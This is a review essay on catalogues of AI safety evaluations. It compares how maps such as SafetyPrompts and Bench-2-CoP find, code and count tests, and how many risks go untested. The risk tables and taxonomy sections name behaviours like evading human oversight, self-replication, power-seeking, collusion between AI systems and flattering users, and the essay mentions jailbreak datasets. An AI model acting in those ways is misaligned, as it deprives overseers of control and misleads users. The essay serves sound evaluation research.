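# Systematic maps of AI safety evaluations: what they show and what they miss

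## What AI safety evaluations are and who has mapped them

An AI safety evaluation is a test or study that measures whether an AI system can cause harm or does cause it. The harm may affect a whole society, a group, or one person, such as when a chatbot reveals someone's private data. Researchers have published such evaluations since at least 2018, and since 2023 others have catalogued them to see what the field tests and what it leaves out. A map of the field is a catalogue that classifies these evaluations and draws conclusions about their coverage. If a category has few or no entries, the map's compilers call this a coverage gap.

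*Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* (Rauh, Marchal and colleagues, 2024) defines safety broadly, as the absence or successful mitigation of danger or harm. It stresses that no evaluation is neutral, because someone has to choose which harm to measure and which result is safe enough. Safety tests also differ from ordinary tests of skill in that a more capable model may do worse on them. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this by comparing OpenAI's GPT-5 with the much older GPT-2. GPT-5 writes more coherently and knows far more, but a safety test may rank it lower because it can produce harmful material, such as a weapon design, that GPT-2 cannot.

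### One test item and its score

The NESSiE benchmark shows how a test turns behaviour into a number. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (Solanke, 2026) describes its cases as pairs, in which the model must withhold forbidden information in one case and supply information that the user may have in the other. In an invented example, the instructions give an office assistant a door code and allow it to share the code only with staff. A visitor asks for the code in one case, and a staff member asks in the other. A program then searches both replies for the code. The model fails on safety if the code appears in the reply to the visitor, and on helpfulness if it is missing from the reply to the staff member.

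The same replies yield three scores: the share of safe replies, the share of helpful replies, and the share of pairs in which the model got both right. A model that refuses every request scores 100% on safety and zero on the other two. The separate safety and helpfulness scores can also mislead in less extreme cases. If a model passes 70 of 100 safety cases and 70 of the 100 matching helpfulness cases, a reader who sees only those two scores cannot tell where the joint score falls between 40% and 70%, because it depends on how many failures fall in the same pairs.

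Searching for a keyword works here because the forbidden content is a fixed string, but most harmful content has no fixed wording. AI Verify Foundation's *Cataloguing LLM Evaluations* (2023), a Singaporean guide to tests of large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots), lists other ways to score replies: by a formula or rule, by human raters, or by another model. The guide cites an estimate that rating by model costs 22 times less than rating by people and takes 129 times less time. It also warns that a model may favour long answers or answers it wrote itself.

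### Benchmarks, red teams, dangerous capabilities and real users

NESSiE is a benchmark, a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare models. Every model is tested on the same items, so a score from March can be compared with one from June, at least if the models were not trained on the answers.

In red teaming, a tester, who may be a person or another model, tries to make the model misbehave and adjusts each prompt in response to the last reply. This is less uniform than asking every model a fixed set of questions, but a good red team can find a failure that nobody had thought to write a question for. The outcome depends on the team's skill, and the AI Verify Foundation notes that there is no agreed way to choose or instruct red team members. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) makes a related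 distinction between directed evaluation, which picks a harm, turns it into something observable and measures it, and exploratory evaluation, which probes a system without a fixed target and may suggest what to measure next.

A "dangerous capability evaluation" measures whether a model could give serious help with, for example, biological weapons, cyberattacks or automated AI research. The AI Verify Foundation also includes persuasion and a model's ability to copy itself and escape control. The term doesn't specify a method, so the tester may use a benchmark of exam questions, a red team, or a hands-on task such as breaking into a practice network. With any of these methods, the better the model does, the stronger the case for safeguards.

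None of this shows what happens when ordinary people use the system. In the case of misinformation, a benchmark can measure how often a model produces false statements. Whether anyone believes them depends on the reader and the setting, so researchers need experiments with people, or observation in a workplace such as a hospital. Whether false beliefs then spread through a society depends on its media and institutions, which researchers must study with other methods. Weidinger and colleagues therefore sort evaluations into three layers: what the system can do, how people interact with it, and how it affects the wider systems around them. These layers can overlap. For example, a red-teaming exercise normally measures the system, but it can also measure how much effort a malicious user needs.

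### Who relies on the results

Developers use evaluations to find and reduce harmful behaviour while building a model, and to decide whether to release it. Regulators use them to decide which models need supervision. For example, Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act relies on benchmarks to help identify models that pose systemic risk. Results also reach buyers and the public. Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) observe in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* that benchmark scores appear in marketing material, procurement guidelines and policy debate, outside the research setting the benchmarks were designed for.

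Few of these readers run the tests themselves, partly because of the cost. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) point out in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* that policymakers and users generally take the results from a developer's documentation, such as the system card, which describes a released model and reports tests of it. When Stanford researchers ran their broad test suite HELM once on 30 models in 2022, access to the commercial models cost $38,000, even with two companies waiving their fees, and the open models took 20,000 hours on specialised processors.

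A reader who depends on other people's tests needs to know which tests are missing. If a document reports no problems with voice cloning, for example, the developer may have looked and found none, nobody may have looked, or no suitable test may exist. Early testing also misses some problems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of AI agents relying on outdated information, which may come to light only in real use. Nor can the reader assume that somebody else is filling the gaps. In *The Evals Gap* (2024), Apollo Research worries that policymakers and companies overestimate how many good safety evaluations exist and underestimate how long it takes to develop one. This is an informed impression from its dealings with governments, safety institutes and developers, not a measurement.

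### How fast the field has grown

*SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2024) gives the clearest figures on growth. It reviews 144 openly available text datasets for evaluating or improving the safety of language models. The earliest, from mid-2018, test for gender bias in programs that work out whom a pronoun refers to. Only 9 datasets appeared before the end of 2020, followed by 16 in 2021, 17 in 2022, 43 in 2023 and 59 in 2024. About 70% of the total appeared in the two years after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Röttger and colleagues expected 2025 to set another record.

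In Solanke's catalogue of 195 benchmarks, the number of new benchmarks per year rose by 307% in 2023 to a peak of 57, then fell by 18% in 2024 and more steeply in 2025. Solanke suggests that the field is moving from making benchmarks to curating and refining them. That may be true, but the catalogue would show the same decline if its compiler tended to hear of new benchmarks late, and the yearly counts cannot distinguish between the two explanations. Both catalogues show the 2023 rise, so it is hardly in doubt, but they show different trends after that.

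The size of a map also depends on how thoroughly its compilers search. The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) is an annual survey of research on keeping advanced AI under control. According to its *Methodology*, the review grew from about 300 links in 2024 to about 800 in 2025, and the compilers credit both a growing field and a more thorough search. They estimate that the field grows by around 20% a year. If that estimate is roughly right, the more thorough search accounts for most of the increase.

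The number of named AI safety datasets has grown faster than the amount of original test material, since many new datasets reuse older content. In the SafetyPrompts review, 34 of the 59 datasets from 2024 took some or all of their content from older datasets, compared with 10 of the 43 from 2023. The number made entirely from new material therefore fell from 33 to 25. Those 25 exclude another 24 datasets from 2024 that combined reused content with new material.

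### The maps and what they count

The maps differ because their compilers had different purposes. Weidinger, Rauh and their colleagues at Google DeepMind built a repository of evaluations to find out which harms, modalities (forms of model input or output, such as text, image or audio) and settings lacked tests. They published it in 2023 and a revised analysis in 2024; together these form the DeepMind map. The Singaporean catalogue is for organisations that are considering building or deploying a language model and want to know which tests to run. SafetyPrompts began as a website to help researchers find datasets.

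Later maps address narrower questions. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) compared individual benchmark questions with the risk categories in the EU's Code of Practice, which turns the AI Act's demands on developers of general-purpose models into concrete commitments. Reuel and colleagues in the Evaluating Evaluations (EvalEval) Coalition examined who reports tests of AI's social impacts, from bias to carbon emissions. Yu and colleagues judged benchmarks by the standards of safety engineering, and Solanke recorded how each benchmark defines its metrics. The most recent map, *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026), is also a working tool. It links benchmarks to harms and harms to four risks from the Code of Practice, then runs models on selected benchmark items and displays their scores.

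| Map | Date | Unit counted | Entries | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The DeepMind map, by Weidinger and colleagues and Rauh and colleagues | 2023, revised 2024 | Evaluations, including red-teaming exercises and studies of users | More than 200 | Find harms, modalities and settings that lack tests |
| *Cataloguing LLM Evaluations*, by the AI Verify Foundation | October 2023 | Evaluation frameworks, benchmarks and papers | An annexed list in five categories | Set out common terms and a minimum set of tests before deployment |
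| SafetyPrompts, by Röttger and colleagues | Cutoff December 2024 | Open text datasets | 144 | Help researchers find datasets and see what is missing |
| Bench-2-CoP, by Prandi and colleagues | August 2025 | Single questions | 194,955, from 6 benchmarks | Compare common benchmarks with the EU Code of Practice |
| The EvalEval study, by Reuel and colleagues | November 2025 | Developers' release reports and later sources | 186 and 248 | Establish who reports tests of social impacts |
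| *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025*, evaluation pages | Year to November 2025 | Papers under research headings | 183 listings under 12 headings, with repeats possible | Help researchers find their way around current work |
| The 210-benchmark review, by Yu and colleagues | January 2026 | Benchmarks | 210 | Judge benchmarks by the standards of safety engineering |
| AISafetyBenchExplorer, by Solanke | April 2026 | Benchmarks, with their metrics | 195 | Show what each benchmark's scores mean |
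| *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* | September 2026 | Benchmarks and single items | 19 and 1,188 | Test models for four risks in the EU Code of Practice |

The column of entries does not reliably rank the maps by size. Of the 194,955 questions, 89% come from two benchmarks: MMLU, an exam in 57 school and university subjects, with 115,700, and BBQ, a test of social bias, with 58,492. Most of the six benchmarks do not test safety. Prandi and colleagues deliberately included general tests of knowledge and reasoning to see how far the tests that companies habitually report bear on the law. Röttger and colleagues exclude such tests from SafetyPrompts. Under their rules, the six benchmarks would yield only two entries, BBQ and TruthfulQA, a set of 790 questions designed to elicit common falsehoods.

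SafetyPrompts counts each of its 144 datasets once, although the largest has 21.5 million prompts and the smallest has 40. One of these datasets, HolisticBias, combines 26 sentence templates, such as "I am an [attribute1] who is [attribute2]", with some 600 descriptive terms. This produces about 459,800 test cases, more than twice the number of questions in Bench-2-CoP.

Some datasets are not evaluations. SafetyPrompts includes 6 datasets of exemplary conversations meant for training models, not testing them. The DeepMind map counts a set of inputs as an evaluation only if it comes with a metric and somebody has published results from a generative AI system. It also counts experiments on how users respond to a chatbot, which SafetyPrompts leaves out unless they also yield a suitable text dataset. The EvalEval study covers reports. A single report may describe a dozen tests or none, and the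 same test may appear in many reports, so the number of reports gives some indication of disclosure but very little of how many tests exist.

Even the two maps that both count benchmarks, which list 210 in January 2026 and 195 in April 2026, can't be used to measure change over time, because their compilers drew up the lists separately. Adding totals would also be misleading, because the maps overlap. TruthfulQA, for example, appears in SafetyPrompts, in Bench-2-CoP and among the tests that the Singaporean catalogue recommends.

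The choice of unit also affects percentages. MMLU counts for about 146 times as much as TruthfulQA in a percentage of all questions, but the two count equally in a percentage of all benchmarks.

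## How the maps find and select evaluations

Building a map requires deciding what counts as an evaluation, where to look for candidates, what to record about each one and how to check the work. Any of these decisions can create a gap in coverage. For example, SafetyPrompts contains no tests of image generators because, under its rules, it includes only text, so their absence is not evidence that such tests are rare.

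### Inclusion criteria

The DeepMind map includes academic papers and online reports if they contain results from a generative AI system. Rauh and colleagues, who revised the map in 2024, also set a publication window from 1 January 2018 to 15 December 2023. The results requirement limits the map to tests that researchers have already run on such systems. Weidinger and colleagues found no evaluations of video output in 2023, but a footnote cites three earlier works on harm in video, which they left out because nobody had applied them to generative AI. The count of zero is accurate under the rule, but a team building such a test could have started from those works.

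SafetyPrompts includes a dataset if it consists of text that a user could put to a chatbot, is publicly available on GitHub or Hugging Face (websites where researchers share code and data), and explicitly concerns safety. Röttger and colleagues define safety broadly to include social bias, toxic language, malicious requests, flattery of the user, power-seeking, moral values and attempts to trick a model out of its safeguards. Datasets can be in any language and under any licence. Röttger and colleagues exclude datasets for models that write code, as well as tests of factual accuracy that don't bear directly on safety. They don't judge quality, because they think a dataset's usefulness depends on what someone wants it for.

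The two sets of rules can treat the same work in opposite ways. If a company publishes a report on a red-teaming exercise but doesn't release the prompts, the DeepMind map can include the exercise, but SafetyPrompts can't because there is nothing to download. A 2018 dataset on gender and pronouns qualifies for SafetyPrompts because someone could test a modern model on its sentences, but it qualifies for the DeepMind map only once someone has done so and published the result. Neither map can include a test that a company never mentions in public.

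### Three ways of searching

For the first DeepMind map, the thirteen authors and their reviewers listed every benchmark and method they knew of by 10 October 2023. Experts can do this quickly, and they recognise relevant work whatever terms it uses. But the list depends on who is in the group, and all thirteen authors worked at Google DeepMind. Weidinger and colleagues do not assume that their map is comprehensive.

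Rauh and colleagues searched more systematically for the 2024 version. They queried Google Scholar, Web of Science and the websites of major AI policy organisations. Their search terms were the risk areas in their taxonomy, the names of well-known models such as GPT, Llama and Claude, and general words such as "evaluation", "audit" and "social impact". They also read the system cards and technical documentation of those models and invited submissions through an online form. They then ran a reverse citation search, which normally means looking up later papers that cite a known one.

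This search reached well beyond what one group knew, but its results still depended on the search terms. A paper about a harm that the taxonomy leaves out matches none of the risk terms, so the search is most likely to miss evaluations that would show the taxonomy is too narrow. The model names in the search terms favour tests of famous systems. Rauh and colleagues also searched only publications in English, which they list as a limitation of the map. The map appeared on 16 October 2024, ten months after its cutoff, and SafetyPrompts dates 59 new datasets to that year.

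Röttger and colleagues considered a keyword search and rejected it. Combining terms such as "language model", "safety" and "dataset" returns thousands of results on Google Scholar but misses many relevant datasets, because papers on toxic conversation or social bias often don't mention safety. Rauh and colleagues' risk terms help find some of these papers, since a paper on bias will probably contain the word "bias", but they don't reduce the number of results. The methodology section of the 2024 paper does not give the number of publications the team examined or rejected, so a reader can't tell how thoroughly the team reviewed the results.

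SafetyPrompts instead grew in three steps. It began in January 2024 as a website listing 44 datasets that its compilers knew from earlier work. They then advertised the site to researchers on Twitter and Reddit and asked what was missing, which added 51 more. In the third step, a snowball search, they read the paper that introduced each dataset, looked for further datasets among the works it cited, and did the same with every new find. This added another 49, bringing the total to 144.

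The compilers' own knowledge and the public appeal produced 95 datasets, and references produced the rest, about a third of the final list. Snowball search seldom finds very recent datasets, because references lead backwards in time, and it can't find a dataset that none of the others cite, however old it is. An appeal on social media probably favors new datasets, because people who have just released one have a good reason to submit it.

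### Coding and checking

Once a map has its entries, coders assign them to categories. Weidinger and colleagues coded each evaluation by the risk it covers, its layer (system, interaction or wider effects) and the modality of the output. They acknowledge that coding only the output doesn't distinguish between inputs, so describing a photograph and answering a written question both count as text. Rauh and colleagues recorded the modality of the test separately from that of the model, because a researcher may give a text-only test to a model that also handles images. Some evaluations don't fit either scheme. A study of carbon emissions has no obvious modality, so Rauh and colleagues classified such studies by the kind of output the AI system produces.

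Röttger and colleagues record 23 pieces of information about each dataset, including its purpose, size, languages, licence, the authors' institutions, and whether people or machines wrote the entries. For purpose, the coder must choose exactly one of five categories: broad safety, narrow safety, value alignment, bias or other. The category counts therefore add up to 144, but a dataset that belongs in two categories appears in only one. *A Living Catalogue of Open Datasets for LLM Safety* (Röttger, 2025), the website version of the map, lists a test for gender bias in moral judgements under bias, so anyone counting the value alignment datasets would miss it.

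AISafetyBenchExplorer lists its metrics on a separate sheet, with a row for each. Solanke used fixed vocabularies for fields such as task type. The extraction prompt, presumably written for a language model, requires every record to be traceable. The paper describes in some detail how the data were recorded but gives no search method or inclusion rules, so it is hard to know why a benchmark is missing. Solanke may have looked and found nothing, found the benchmark and rejected it, or never come across it.

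Two reviewers assessed every candidate for SafetyPrompts. The methodology sections of the two DeepMind papers do not report how often different coders agreed. Even a 5% error rate in categorizing 200 evaluations would misplace ten of them. That would hardly alter a category with 80 entries, but it could empty one that should have two or three, or add entries to one that should be empty.

Publishing the data also lets outsiders check it. Röttger and colleagues released their spreadsheet and code, and their paper is detailed enough that readers can find small inconsistencies from the text alone. The first version, with a cutoff of 1 March 2024, reports 77 datasets from the first two steps and 35 more from snowball search, which add up to 112, but it gives the total as 102. The second version counts 43 datasets from 2023 and 59 from 2024, but the full list in its appendix cites 41 with the year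 2023 and 61 with 2024. These differences are too small to affect conclusions about coverage, but the second somewhat affects those about trends.

### How much a first list misses

The history of SafetyPrompts gives a rough idea of how complete a list is when it relies on experts' knowledge. The first list, from January 2024, had 44 datasets. The same team later found 144, of which 85 already existed at the end of 2023, according to the yearly counts. The first list therefore contained at most 52% of those 85.

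The true share was probably lower than 52%. Röttger and colleagues date each dataset by the most recent version of its paper, so a dataset that appeared online in 2023 and at a conference in 2024 counts towards 2024. At least eight of the datasets dated 2024 were already public in 2023: XSTest, SimpleSafetyTests, RuLES, HEx-PHI, GPTFuzzer, GlobalOpinionQA, DecodingTrust and GEST. Adding them to the 85 gives about 93 and lowers the share to about 47%.

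The final list is also incomplete, as Röttger and colleagues expect. By 4 April 2025, Röttger had added five datasets to the website. Two of them, PHTest and PolygloToxicityPrompts, date from autumn 2024, before the review's cutoff on 17 December. Any dataset from before 2024 that the review missed would lower the first list's share further.

The 52% figure does not apply directly to the 2023 DeepMind map, because that map drew on more people's knowledge and the 44 datasets were only meant as a start. But both lists relied on what a group of experts already knew, which raises the question of what would follow if a map covered only about half of its field.

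If the omissions were random, they would have little effect on percentages. A map that misses half the tests of bias and half the tests of privacy still shows their relative numbers fairly well. Counts for small categories are less reliable. Suppose a search has a 52% chance of finding any given evaluation, independently of the others. A category that contains one evaluation then has a 48% chance of looking empty. With two evaluations the chance is 23%, with three it is 11%, and with five it is under 3%. A category that looks empty could therefore easily contain one or two evaluations, but is very unlikely to contain a dozen.

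Omissions are unlikely to be so random, though. A group that doesn't follow speech research may miss every test of speech, even if there are a dozen. An empty category is therefore better evidence of a gap in the field if the compilers searched specifically for that category or asked people who work on it.

### Estimating what is on neither list

Researchers can compare two separate lists of evaluations to try to estimate how many are missing from both. Biologists use a similar method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. Suppose they catch 100 fish in a lake, mark them and put them back. Later they catch 50 fish and find marks on 10. Since a fifth of the second catch is marked, the 100 marked fish are probably about a fifth of all the fish in the lake, which would make the total about 500.

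For catalogues, the formula is

N = n1 × n2 / m

where N is the estimated total, n1 and n2 are the sizes of the two lists, and m is the number of entries on both. SafetyPrompts has 144 entries and AISafetyBenchExplorer has 195. Neither paper gives the overlap, so the two values of m below are invented to show how the method works.

| Invented overlap (m) | Different entries on the two lists together | Estimated total (N) | Estimated number on neither list |
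|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 249 | 312 | 63 |
| 60 | 279 | 468 | 189 |

A smaller overlap means a larger estimate, because two searchers who mostly find different things have probably both missed a lot.

The formula works only if both lists sample the same population, which these two do not. SafetyPrompts ends in December 2024, while AISafetyBenchExplorer runs into 2026 and includes benchmarks such as NESSiE that did not exist when Röttger and colleagues finished. It also includes tests of factual accuracy, such as SimpleQA, that their rules exclude. A real estimate would require removing such entries first. If 130 of Solanke's 195 benchmarks and all 144 datasets in SafetyPrompts remained, and the overlap was still 90, the estimate would fall from 312 to 208.

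Matching the entries also takes care, because names vary. "SafetyPrompts" is the name of both the catalogue by Röttger and colleagues and a Chinese dataset listed in it. The six datasets that SafetyPrompts takes from a single paper on safety training might appear as one entry elsewhere. Each missed match makes the counted overlap too small and the estimate too large. With 195 and 144 entries and a true overlap of 90, missing ten matches would raise the estimate from 312 to 351.

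Another problem is that famous tests tend to appear on both lists, while the formula assumes that being on one list makes an entry no more likely to be on the other. Any compiler will know AdvBench, a set of harmful requests with more than 2,600 citations, but few will know a dataset that only its authors have used. The famous tests enlarge the overlap and so lower the estimate.

This effect can be large. Suppose a field has 400 benchmarks, 100 famous and 300 obscure, and two compilers each find 90% of the famous ones and 20% of the obscure ones. Each list then has 90 famous and 60 obscure benchmarks, or 150 in all. If the compilers work independently, the lists should share about 81 famous and 12 obscure benchmarks, or 93 in all. The formula gives an estimate of 150 × 150 / 93, or about 242 benchmarks, instead of the actual 400.

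The two real catalogues show a hint of the same bias. Solanke's paper mentions eleven benchmarks that date from before 2025 and meet SafetyPrompts' inclusion rules, among them AdvBench, XSTest and ToxiGen. SafetyPrompts includes all eleven, but it misses other datasets, such as PHTest and PolygloToxicityPrompts. Authors probably tend to use well-known tests as examples, which would make the eleven an unrepresentative sample of the field.

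Like fame, copying would inflate the overlap if one compiler took entries from the other's list. Solanke does not describe a search, so one can't rule this out. The overlap can also be too small, since two compilers who specialise in different topics will share few entries even if each covers a specialty thoroughly. But fame is probably the stronger influence on general catalogues of safety tests, in which case an estimate from a cleaned and matched pair of lists would be a cautious minimum for the size of the field.

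### Why two catalogues show opposite trends

Of the two catalogues, SafetyPrompts has more new entries in 2024 than in 2023, while AISafetyBenchExplorer has fewer. Solanke gives only the 2023 count and the percentage changes before and after it, so the 2022 and 2024 counts have to be calculated from those.

| Catalogue | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyPrompts, first version (cutoff 1 March 2024) | 16 | 47 | 15 in two months |
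| SafetyPrompts, second version (cutoff 17 December 2024) | 17 | 43 | 59 |
| AISafetyBenchExplorer | 14 | 57 | 47 |

The second version of SafetyPrompts has four fewer datasets from 2023 than the first, even though Röttger and colleagues had searched for longer by then. The dating rule can explain such a drop. XSTest, SimpleSafetyTests, GlobalOpinionQA and GEST are dated 2023 in the first version and 2024 in the second, because newer versions of their papers had come out in the meantime. In an extreme case, Röttger added JailbreakBench to the website on 1 August 2024 and now dates it to December 2024.

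The rule could account for most of the rise. The appendix to the second version lists 61 datasets under 2024 and 41 under 2023. Moving only the eight that were demonstrably public in 2023 leaves 53 for 2024 and 49 for 2023. Moving two more would make the years equal, and moving a third would turn the rise into a fall. But the rule has presumably also moved some datasets from 2022 into 2023, which would lower the corrected figure for 2023. To get the trend right, somebody would have to look up when each dataset first became public.

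It is less clear how Solanke dates benchmarks. The paper's references give 2023 for RuLES and HEx-PHI, which SafetyPrompts puts in 2024, but they also give 2024 for XSTest. If the catalogue generally uses first-release dates, it would put more benchmarks in 2023 than SafetyPrompts does, and the table shows that it does.

Papers that contributed several datasets each do not explain the rise in SafetyPrompts. The paper on safety training contributed six, all dated to 2024, but papers from 2023 also produced groups of datasets. Counting each source once reduces the 2024 total from 61 to 54 and the 2023 total from 41 to 33, which makes the rise steeper.

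Late discovery, which lowers the most recent counts, does not fit the 2024 figures either. Röttger and colleagues closed the SafetyPrompts list two weeks before the end of that year, while Solanke's AISafetyBenchExplorer includes benchmarks from 2026, so Solanke had more than a year to find those from 2024. Late discovery should therefore have lowered the 2024 figure mainly in SafetyPrompts, but SafetyPrompts has the higher figure. Late discovery remains a plausible reason for the steeper fall that Solanke reports for 2025.

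The public appeal may have brought in new datasets more reliably than older ones, because the SafetyPrompts website was open to suggestions throughout 2024. The website records when Röttger added each dataset, so comparing these dates with the first release dates would show whether the appeal favoured recent work.

Differences in scope are harder to assess without Solanke's inclusion rules. The paper mentions only two tests of factual accuracy from before 2025, SimpleQA and MiniCheck, and both date from 2024. They would raise Solanke's figure for that year, so they can't explain why it is lower. But two examples prove little about a catalogue of 195.

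The dating rule is the best-supported explanation because its effect is in the right direction and nearly large enough to account for the difference by itself. SafetyPrompts is therefore weak evidence that the production of new datasets kept growing after 2023, and a modest fall like the one Solanke reports is quite possible. Both catalogues are public, so a researcher could settle much of the question by matching their entries and dating each one by when it first appeared.

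## Which risks are tested, and how the categories shape the answer

The number of tests a map counts for each risk depends partly on which tests exist and partly on the map's taxonomy, the categories its compilers sort tests into. The main maps all show that researchers have tested for bias and factual errors far more often than for loss of human control over AI. The maps differ on how little testing the neglected risks have received, and much of that difference comes from their methods.

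### Six areas of harm

For the 2023 DeepMind map, Weidinger and colleagues merged earlier taxonomies into six areas of harm.

| Area | Harms it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Representation and toxicity | Misrepresenting groups of people; hateful or offensive content | An image generator draws only Christian churches for "a house of worship" |
| Misinformation | Inaccurate or misleading content that gives people false beliefs | A fake picture shows an explosion at the Pentagon |
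| Information and safety | Leaking or inferring private information; supplying hazardous information | A model reproduces private images from its training data |
| Malicious use | Making fraud, weapons and other deliberate harm cheaper or easier | Anyone can produce deepfakes cheaply |
| Human autonomy and integrity | Undermining people's agency; escaping meaningful human control | A trusted chatbot nudges its user towards unsafe behaviour |
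| Socioeconomic and environmental | Inequality; damage to employment, innovation or nature | A company underpays the people who label its data |

Researchers found 83 evaluations of representation harms. Tests were scarcest for three categories of harm: information and safety, human autonomy and integrity, and socioeconomic and environmental.

Many of the 83 evaluations are similar. Fourteen of them (17%) test for bias about binary gender and occupation, such as assuming that nurses are women, and six of those test for nothing else. A model could pass all fourteen and still treat people unfairly because of their religion or social class. Some tests are broader, such as BBQ, which covers nine protected characteristics.

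Weidinger and colleagues accept that the number of tests cannot show whether an area has enough of them, but they go too far in taking an area without tests as a clear sign that nobody can currently evaluate it. A suitable test may exist that nobody has yet tried on generative AI, as happened with video. The areas are also so broad that a study of data centres' water use would count towards socioeconomic and environmental harm while providing no information about jobs.

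How the areas are defined also affects the counts. A coder could put a test of whether a chatbot explains how to grow a pathogen under information and safety, which includes hazardous information, or under malicious use, which includes weapons. In 2023, the short definition of human autonomy and integrity included AI systems that circumvent meaningful human control. In the 2024 version of the map, Rauh and colleagues replaced that phrase with self-determination and the exploitation of psychological vulnerabilities. As a result, a test of whether a model evades its overseers, which clearly fit the 2023 definition, is hard to place using the 2024 short definitions. Rauh and colleagues still report that several areas have very few evaluations.

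### The EU's categories and an AI judge

Bench-2-CoP, by Prandi and colleagues, uses much narrower categories and sorts individual benchmark questions. The EU's Code of Practice distinguishes a model's capabilities (what it can do), its propensities (what it tends to do) and its affordances (what its users and setting make possible). Bench-2-CoP takes 13 capabilities and 9 propensities from the Code and counts the questions that relate to each. It does not count affordances, which depend on how the model is deployed.

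To choose the benchmarks, they read public documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google and listed 23 tests that these companies commonly report. They kept five: MMLU, BBQ, TruthfulQA, CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) and Big Bench Hard (tasks that earlier models did poorly on). They then added Humanity's Last Exam, a newer set of 2,500 questions written by experts, to see whether it matched the Code any better.

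The team could not feasibly label 194,955 questions by hand, so they used a language model. To choose the model, they first had specialists in AI safety, ethics and regulation label a sample of 597 questions: 317 from MMLU, 160 from BBQ and 30 from each of the other four. At least two specialists labelled each question in a fifth of the sample, and they settled disagreements by discussion. Three models then labelled the same 597 questions. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash came closest to the specialists' labels, so the team used it to label the full set.

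The team measured closeness with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of cases in which two raters agree, and p_e is the share in which they would agree by chance. Correcting for chance matters most for rare labels. If a specialist and a model each apply a label to a random 10% of questions, they will agree on 82% of all questions, mostly because both leave the label off. Actual agreement of 95.5% would give a kappa of 0.75. Gemini scored 0.75 on capabilities and 0.82 on propensities. Its labels included 76% of the specialists' capability labels, and 78% of its own capability labels matched theirs.

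| Category in the Code | Type | Questions | Average share of a benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tendency to hallucinate (present false information as fact) | Propensity | 104,640 | 61.6% |
| Discriminatory bias | Propensity | 56,249 | 17.2% |
| Lack of performance reliability | Propensity | 36,258 | 31.2% |
| Processing several modalities | Capability | 9,502 | 7.9% |
| Tendency to use capabilities harmfully | Propensity | 1,857 | 12.4% |
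| Lawlessness | Propensity | 1,353 | 0.8% |
| Long-horizon planning | Capability | 851 | 3.0% |
| Misalignment with human intent | Propensity | 813 | 0.2% |
| Manipulating, persuading or deceiving | Capability | 642 | 0.9% |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | Capability | 31 | 0.02% |
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) capabilities | Capability | 17 | 0.004% |
| Pursuing goals harmfully or seeking power | Propensity | 15 | 0.1% |
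| Self-reasoning | Capability | 11 | 0.2% |
| Autonomy | Capability | 5 | 0.002% |
| Evading human oversight | Capability | 0 | 0% |
| Self-replication or self-improvement | Capability | 0 | 0% |
| Automated AI research and development | Capability | 0 | 0% |
| Colluding with other AI systems | Propensity | 0 | 0% |
| Conflict or poor coordination with other AI systems | Propensity | 0 | 0% |

The three remaining capabilities (controlling physical systems, using tools and learning new tasks) have between 169 and 277 questions each.

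The last column gives all six benchmarks equal weight so that MMLU does not dominate the result. The hallucination label applies to 93% of questions in TruthfulQA, 83% in CommonsenseQA, 77% in MMLU, 74% in Humanity's Last Exam, 36% in Big Bench Hard and 7% in BBQ, for a mean of about 61.6%. The column adds up to more than 100% because a question can have several labels.

These tests cover their categories less well than the large numbers of questions suggest. More than four fifths of the hallucination questions come from MMLU, where the judge counts a wrong answer to a factual question as a hallucination, although getting a date wrong is different from inventing a source. Prandi and colleagues acknowledge this and regard TruthfulQA's 738 questions as the serious test of hallucination. They also point out that reliability means different things in different benchmarks, and that none of the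 six benchmarks checks whether a model gives the same answer on different days. Most of the 9,502 questions under several modalities contain only text, such as a geometry problem that describes a diagram. BBQ alone supplies 96% of the questions on bias.

One result looks like a labelling error. The judge labelled 1,852 of the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam as testing a tendency to use capabilities harmfully, and gave that label to no questions in any other benchmark. Prandi and colleagues attribute this to the exam's forward-looking design, but an academic question with a correct answer gives a model little opportunity to show harmful inclinations. The judge also gave the hallucination label to exactly 1,852 questions from the exam, so it may have attached a fixed set of labels to most of them. The specialists labelled only 30 of the exam's questions, so even a large error there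 would have had a limited effect on the overall kappa. If this is an error, the 12.4% average for the category falls to zero.

### Whether the zeros hold

The validation gives almost no information about the rare categories. If the judge's totals are right, a sample of 597 questions drawn this way had about a 10% chance of including any question on offensive cyber capabilities and about a 5% chance of including any on CBRN capabilities. The kappa scores therefore mostly reflect common labels such as bias and hallucination, and cannot show whether the judge would recognise a question about evading oversight.

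The sample also could not by itself establish that a benchmark has no questions on a topic. If the specialists found no question on self-replication among the 317 from MMLU, up to about 1% of MMLU, or some 1,100 questions, could still be about self-replication, at the usual 95% confidence level.

The zeros are still believable. There is no reason for a law or medical exam to test whether a model can copy itself to another computer, and a multiple-choice question could not show whether it can. The judge also tended to count too many matches, as the text-only "multimodal" questions show, and it still found none here. Prandi and colleagues argue that the zeros would hold even with a considerable margin of error, and they are probably right about these six benchmarks.

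The choice of benchmarks is a bigger problem for any conclusion about the field. MMLU and BBQ supply 89% of the questions, and neither has much to do with the severe risks in the Code. Prandi and colleagues left out SecureBio, a set of specialist biosecurity tests on the list of 23, without giving a reason. OpenAI and Anthropic both report results for SecureBio, as they do for BBQ, which was included. The main criterion was whether a benchmark's questions could evaluate the capabilities and propensities in the Code, and SecureBio's plainly could for biological weapons. Prandi and colleagues may not have had access to the questions, since publishing detailed questions about pathogens is risky.

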